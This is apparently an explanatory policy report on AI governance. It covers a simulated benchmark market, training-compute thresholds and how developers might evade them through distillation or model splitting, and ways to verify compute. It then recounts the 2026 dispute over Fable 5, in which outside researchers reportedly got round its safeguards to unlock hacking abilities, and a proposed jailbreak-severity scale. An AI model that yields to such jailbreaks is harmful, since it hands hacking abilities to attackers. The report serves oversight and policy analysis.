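Each company's model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. Each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently, as does each group of customers. Companies cannot see a benchmark's exact weights, but they learn about them from their scores and decide how to spend their budgets. Higher scores attract customers and funding, while accidents drive customers away and can lead the regulator to intervene.

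Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the benchmark. They ran the simulation 50 times per condition with fixed rules making all the decisions, and ten times per condition with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing the companies, the regulator and the funders.

The main experiment concerned private test questions, which evaluators use to stop developers from training on the answers. It compared five conditions:

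| Condition | What the evaluator kept private |
|---|---|
| All public | Nothing |
| Mixed | Two benchmarks entirely and three partly |
| Mostly private | Most of the material, with a small change in the mix of abilities tested |
| All private | Everything, with a larger change in the mix |
| Private, same mix | Everything, with no change in the mix |

In the runs with a language model, moving from all public to all private questions narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on the three for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. The rule-based runs gave almost the same result, except that the gap widened on one more benchmark. When the private questions tested the same mix of abilities as the public ones, there was no consistent pattern, so the effect in the simulation came from changing the mix rather than from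 secrecy alone.

A private test can mislead if it weights skills differently from its public version. Suppose a model scores 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for clinical reasoning, and the public test gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%. The model's overall score is 60.5. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 65, although the model is no better at medicine. An evaluator with private questions should check that they match the public description of the test. Outsiders cannot easily check this themselves, and the same difficulty applies to PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

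The result follows partly from how the model is built. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from companies changing their behaviour. The simulation also treats training on leaked questions as another cause of a difference in weights, so it provides little evidence about how well secrecy prevents that kind of cheating. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the simulation started with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

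A smaller experiment let companies buy extra attempts and early access to new benchmarks. In the two runs with a language model, this widened the average gap by about 1 point out of 100. The rule-based runs suggested that such sales would concentrate the market in fewer companies. The language model runs suggested the opposite, but two runs are far too few to settle the question.

All these figures describe an invented market. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights themselves and estimated customers' needs from evidence about how different professions use AI. If they counted only customers who care most about safety, the direction of the result would change for four of the 13 benchmarks. They offer the findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

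They also explain how the simulation could study mandatory disclosure of internal test results and audits of voluntary safety promises, but they have not yet run either experiment.

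## Disclosed computing power as a signal to outsiders

Developers can choose which test scores to publish, but training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments and researchers therefore also look at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers.

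### Why compute is a useful indicator

A developer can estimate a model's training compute, unlike its test scores, before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several other reasons for using it. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Compute costs money, so a rule based on it mostly affects rich companies. Outsiders may also be able to check how much hardware a company used without seeing its weights or data.

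Chips are physical objects, which makes them harder to copy and hide than data or algorithms. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so a system for tracking chips would need only a few companies to cooperate.

Compute is only loosely linked to capability. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, rather than to track particular levels of capability over time.

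### Two estimates of one training run

The first way to estimate training compute starts from the model. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token of text. Two of these calculate the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

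$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The other way starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, for 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieved 40% of their top speed. The total is

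$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (4.5 \times 10^{6}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If the developer claimed to have trained the same model on the same chips in 30 days, an outsider would have good reason to question the claim, because the chips would have had to run at 69% of their top speed. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and look for discrepancies like this one.

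Two matching estimates can still be false, because the developer supplies the numbers for both. If the developer halved both the number of tokens and the number of days, each method would give $1.8 \times 10^{25}$. To catch this, an outsider needs at least one figure from a source other than the developer, such as an electricity bill.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the first method should count only those. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters, the total would fall to $3.6 \times 10^{24}$.

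### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that threshold and may estimate the total by either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Even with a 30% error, the example model would be well above the threshold.

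The threshold would be lower than those in California and New York, which are both $10^{26}$ operations (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). New York has delayed enforcement of its law, the RAISE Act, until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

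Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower these compute thresholds. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to $10^{26}$, because the lower one would include older models that probably posed no systemic risk and give the regulator too many models to examine. They also acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds, since developers can then reach the same ability with less compute.

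Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. After its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety, David Sacks objected on 30 November that this threshold could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection would be much weaker if the rule covered only large companies. California's law already has both a compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

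### What developers disclose and outsiders estimate

Leading developers usually keep their compute totals secret from competitors. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would help competitors but thought the issue was too important to keep the figure secret.

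According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A reply in the thread points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more computing power. McCandlish did not give a total for each model, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular model was just below the figure or far below it.

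In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its compute. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and research carried out by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figures cover a single week and give only shares. Without totals, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic's 6% is more or less compute than a 10% share at another company.

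Much of the most useful information remains private. METR had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Outside researchers often have to start from spending instead. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study by You from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. But this spending also pays for serving customers and running experiments, so outsiders can learn very little about any one model from the total. If a chip cost $3 an hour,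 the 52-day run in the example would cost $75 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

Estimates of a single run can also be very imprecise. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer used 15,000 to 25,000 chips at 30–50% of their top speed for 40 to 65 days. The total could be anywhere from $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ to $7.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That range would place the model between the European and American thresholds, but it would be too wide to compare the model with a similar competitor.

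Public claims differ even more. Sacks said leading models used roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP. Four days later, McCandlish said most of the year's Claude models had used less than a tenth of that. They may have had different models in mind, but outsiders cannot check this.

A low compute total is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that a model is weak or that its developer has found a much more efficient way to train a strong one. By contrast, customers broadly agree that a higher safety score is better, so a developer's silence about its score should look bad.

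### What a compute total misses

Most obviously, disclosed compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. Suppose these halved the compute needed for a given ability each year. If a model took $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train in 2024, an equally capable model in 2026 would need only $4 \times 10^{25}$ and would fall below a $10^{26}$ threshold that the older model exceeded.

McCandlish says many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, and that progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research. He adds that because the rules rely on the $10^{26}$ threshold, they have already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face. According to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025), Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about ten models would reach $10^{26}$ by 2026. Even if that forecast was right, a list of those ten would omit some of the most advanced models.

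Measurements of pretraining suggest the same thing. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models in November 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better algorithms can all lower the loss, so the acceleration does not prove that algorithms were responsible.

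Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

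Calculating compute from parameters and tokens also misses later training if it counts only the pretraining text. The legal totals are broader, and California's includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. But even a complete total counts every operation equally, though an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more or far less ability than one spent on pretraining.

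OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

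A limit on total training compute would at least count both stages, so developers could not avoid it by moving work from one stage to the other. Better algorithms would still weaken the limit every year. Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Training totals also exclude the compute used to run a model, and a model that reasons for longer often does better. For the 400-billion-parameter example, a run of 100 million tokens would take about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so 450,000 such runs would equal the training total. One user could therefore use a great deal of compute on a single hard problem, and get much better results, without moving the model closer to a legal threshold.

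Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, creates a different problem because a model can learn from one above the European threshold while staying well below it. Suppose the example model, which is above the threshold, writes a trillion tokens to teach a smaller model with 40 billion parameters. Writing them takes about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens, including these, takes $3.6 \times 10^{24}$. The EU's method counts the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, but this brings the smaller model's total to only $4.4 \times 10^{24}$.

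Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by dividing the work among several models. Five specialist models that each take $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train take $4 \times 10^{25}$ in total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all the compute that contributes directly to a model's final weights, which would cover a model made by merging the five. But the developer could keep them separate and send each question to the right specialist, so that customers see one product while each model stays below the threshold. Brookings reports a similar worry that companies will aim to stay just under California's threshold.

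The EU has a partial remedy, because its AI Office can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the computing threshold. But the office first has to learn that the model is dangerous from something other than its computing power.

### How to check a claim

Outsiders can check some claims about compute without a developer's help. Satellite images show large data centres and their power connections, for example. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that such methods reveal little about the calculations inside, so detailed checks need the owner's cooperation. The main options are:

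| Method | What it can detect | How it can fail | What it reveals about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and cloud records | The most compute a company could have used | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad may not appear | The size of its stock of chips, its suppliers and its spending |
| Power use | Whether enough chips were running for the claimed time | Serving customers also takes power, and newer chips do more work with the same amount | How busy each site is |
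| On-chip measurements | Energy use and traffic between chips; future versions might identify the calculation itself | The owner may tamper with the device or forge its readings | Little if the device reports only a total, but raw readings may hold clues to the model's design |
| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are present and their seals and logs are intact | Inspectors see only the sites they know about, on the days they visit | The site's layout, staff and security |

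If each of the 20,000 chips in the example draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the site would use about 25 gigawatt-hours over 52 days. If the meter showed half that, the developer's claim about its hardware would be false. If it showed the expected amount, the chips were probably running, but they might have been answering customers' questions rather than training a model. Monitoring the connections between chips could help determine which they were doing, because training one large model requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly.

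The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and connection monitors that could be added to existing chips. These would not reveal what a chip is calculating. More advanced devices might prove almost anything about a calculation without exposing secrets, but experts disagree widely about whether they would work between rival states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

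Proving that a developer used less than a certain amount of compute is much harder than proving that it used more. An inspector can confirm that a model took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP with good evidence of one large run, but to confirm Anthropic's claim that a model took less, the inspector has to rule out extra training anywhere else, including on rented chips. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make extra training even harder to rule out.

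Even on that assumption, they think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within about five years of serious effort, although states cannot do so today. One scheme would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that all sides had inspected. That shared site could check sensitive records and report only whether they matched the developer's claim. Its staff would not have to see the model, but every government involved would have to trust the building and its machines.

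Some checks need no new hardware. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent large numbers of chips, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help employees report a secret training run. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This is less useful now that a better algorithm may explain a strong result from modest compute, but it could still reveal undisclosed distillation.

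A different approach accounts for all of a company's compute instead of one model's. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of every workload and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. This would cover experiments and small runs that a total for the finished model leaves out. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, such as labelling research as customer service, but argue that additional audits could limit the error to about 6%.

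### Reporting before and during training

A report before training would warn governments earlier than a test before release. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that developers report their plans in advance, building on the promise in the Seoul commitments to assess risks before and during training. A developer would state when training will start and end, how much compute it will use and where, what data it will use, and how capable it expects the model to be. It would also name the outside testers and say how long they will have to test the model.

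Testers could then reserve staff for the right weeks. Governments could check the figures for consistency, since a long run on a large cluster should produce a capable model. If a developer planned such a run but predicted only a small improvement, officials could ask why.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give a first notice when they have allocated the compute, typically three or four weeks before training. They recommend a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. The first notice has limited value for judging danger because there is no model to test yet.

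The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger version in which cloud companies, before giving a developer access to a large cluster, would confirm that it had notified the authorities. This would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because it would be checking itself.

Reports during training matter because a model may turn out more capable than its developer predicted. Belfield wants developers to explain in advance how they will monitor for this. But many developers now update models continually, so it can be hard to say when a training run begins or ends. A rule could require a report each time cumulative training compute grows by a fixed amount, such as $10^{25}$ FLOP.

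Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. Training dates can reveal when a model will be released, and compute totals give competitors an idea of costs. Belfield proposes giving the public a limited version and the home government the full one. For example, the public might learn only that a model will take between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. However, a foreign government that could not see the full report would have little reason to trust it.

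Belfield considers the paperwork a small burden, since a company planning an expensive training run already has the information. Security is a more serious objection, because a report that names the data centre and describes its defences could help a spy or saboteur. Belfield would therefore limit details of the defences to trusted bodies. The location may be hard to keep secret anyway, since satellites can pick out the gas turbines beside a data centre that draws a gigawatt.

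## The voluntary testing regime in the United States in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump invited AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that government staff had already helped test.

### The executive order of 2 June

Some developers were already giving CAISI early access to their models, as the accounting firm EY noted, so Trump's executive order extended an existing practice. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he thought an earlier draft might endanger America's lead over China. He later signed the final version without a ceremony.

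Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model does well enough on the test to be a "covered frontier model". Because the test is classified, developers have to ask whether a model is covered, and the framework lets them do so while the model is still under development.

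The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* instead describes them as coming before general release.

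The framework has to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property, including from government insiders. But the order states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

The testing section may not be read as authorising a compulsory licence or any other required permission to release a model. But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws.

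Developers had good reasons to take part. They could learn from the government's classified assessments and influence who got their models first. They might also gain customers, because Trump told officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Companies could find it awkward to refuse to take part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. If a company refused, the government might also first hear about a flaw in its model from somebody else.

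### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

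Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic had warned that probably no developer could prevent narrower jailbreaks.

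Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Officials described the directive as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities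 of the more advanced model. A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first warnings.

The Center for AI Safety makes a good point in the government's favour. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards. If people could easily get round those safeguards, anyone could have used the version that Anthropic was withholding.

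Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of the calls. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details at first and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would stop nearly all releases of leading models.

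Outsiders can't tell which account of the calls is right, because both rely largely on unnamed sources. Anthropic's technical claim is easier to check, because others can test the older models. But they would need Amazon's report, and publishing it could help attackers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

The timing was also hard on Anthropic, which had to meet unwritten expectations. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new order, but the agencies had until 1 August to create the classified test and the framework.

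### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

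Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

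Anthropic presented its own commitments as deeper collaboration with the government. It promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to lend technical staff to help with testing. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to supply computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic had a commercial reason to improve relations with the government, too. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors might worry about a company whose models the government could switch off.

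Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared standard for judging jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

1. How much a jailbreak lets someone do that existing tools do not.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. How easily other people could find the technique.

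Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work. It would score high on the first two criteria if it had unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, as Fox Business reported. A common scale would have shown both sides which facts to check, although it could not have shown who was right.

The first criterion could also become too lenient. If each new model were slightly more dangerous than the best one already on sale, no jailbreak would ever add much to what people could already do, even though the total danger kept growing.

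### Whether the directive was lawful

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter or explain the legal basis for it. According to both Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, Commerce can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country.

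Commerce can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter. It had often done this to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible, though its strength depends on what Commerce was trying to control.

| What Commerce may have been controlling | Why export law might apply | The difficulty |
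|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Weights are a piece of technology that someone could send abroad | Ordinary users never receive them, so the rule would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff |
| Dangerous answers | Answers could contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools | Banning all foreign use makes sense only if the safeguards do not work |
| Any use of the model | This would explain why the directive was so broad | Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software |

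In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover such access. The government's best answer is that it needed a total ban as a precaution while it doubted the safeguards. A ban on sharing the weights with foreign staff could have made the problem worse by excluding some of the researchers needed to fix it.

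Trump's order of 2 June did not clearly forbid the directive, since the government could say it was using its powers under export law. But the result looked a lot like the licensing the order disclaimed. When Lutnick ended the controls, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

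Anthropic wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. In an essay published days before the directive, Dario Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism.

Rozenshtein reported that the government apparently had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. This gave critics reason to suspect a political motive, though it doesn't prove one. Officials could reply that Anthropic was the only company that had handled a warning badly.

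### Whether cooperation protected Anthropic

Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not prevent the directive. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test this model. Their tests could not rule out a flaw that someone else would find, and the order did not protect developers that had taken part.

Cooperation may have helped shorten the dispute. CAISI could test the new safeguards quickly, partly because it already knew the company. By late June, an administration official had said that Anthropic "has worked positively with the government", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The controls ended after 18 days. But the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

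Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns. If so, companies protect themselves by doing what officials ask after they find a problem, rather than by giving them access beforehand. OpenAI's experience fits this. At the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the public launch. It avoided a directive like Anthropic's, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

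Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a company 100, and early testing costs it 3. If testing cuts the chance of a forced withdrawal from 10% to 5%, the company saves 5 on average and should take part. A cut to only 8% saves 2, which is less than the testing costs, so the company loses overall unless it values the tests for other reasons. Nobody can estimate the real chances from one or two cases, but the Fable 5 dispute probably made developers less confident that testing would protect them.

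Declining to join a testing scheme did not protect a developer either, because the Commerce Department's powers do not depend on participation. In Han and colleagues' model of safety pledges, a firm that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty. An American developer in 2026 could not count on the same treatment, which made the government's invitation hard to refuse.

The dispute may also lead other developers to give outside testers less access, or to insist that testers report problems to the developer first. Amazon found a flaw in a partner's model, the government acted on it, and the partner lost its two newest products for more than two weeks.

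### The August framework

The voluntary framework covers tests of a model's hacking ability before its wider release. A White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished it on time and said that talks on the next steps had begun, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

The government had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News. It could publish the procedure without revealing the test questions. Developers would benefit from knowing how officials respond to a bad result and whether a company can challenge it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the government has fixed the problems that the Fable 5 dispute exposed.

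### The White House accord of 29 September

By September, AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and Congress was considering new rules. On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, where they agreed to the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Each company that signed the accord agreed to set technical controls on its AI systems, have an internal team monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord mostly relies on companies to check themselves, whereas the government tests models under the June framework.

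OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so not signing the accord does not mean that a company refuses outside tests.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord after a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support from other guests. The companies could therefore influence the terms before agreeing to them. Signing also let them respond to public alarm with little immediate burden, since the accord had no deadlines or penalties.

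Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so signing it did not guarantee that the companies would avoid stricter rules. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

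On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
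| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to say whether the companies will keep their promises. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor and announced a plan, but they will find it harder to judge the audits. The companies have also not agreed on a deadline for the audits. The promise to hold a board meeting is weaker still, because the companies only "aim" to hold one.

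Some commitments may also change little at a company such as Anthropic, which already has safety researchers and has shown an outside group the full text of a risk report. A company with less experience of outside review may have to do more. Auditors at both kinds of company will face the conflict of interest that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is meant to address.

### CAISSI's independence

Government testers could check the companies' work, but they have lost much of their independence and public role. In June, Trump gave the NSA and other security agencies a large part in testing instead of putting CAISI at the centre. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety.

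In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

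On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials. It also reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the centre has had only an acting director since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

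Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that officials could also interfere against a developer. Anthropic could cite CAISI's judgement that its safeguards were strong, even though it was in conflict with the administration. If the testers answer to the White House, a developer that is out of favour may doubt that it will get a fair technical assessment.

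Other people argue that the move could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. It might also get technical evidence to senior officials before they act against a developer. A published rule barring political staff from altering test results could preserve some of these benefits without making the results less credible.

The centre still publishes some work. Its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI appeared after the reported instruction in June, and in November it released draft guidance on measuring uplift. But by August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Developers may welcome the secrecy because they no longer risk a bad public result, but without that risk, customers learn less from a company's decision to take part.

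### The attempt to make reviews compulsory

Congress's efforts to replace this system with legal duties failed in the autumn. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

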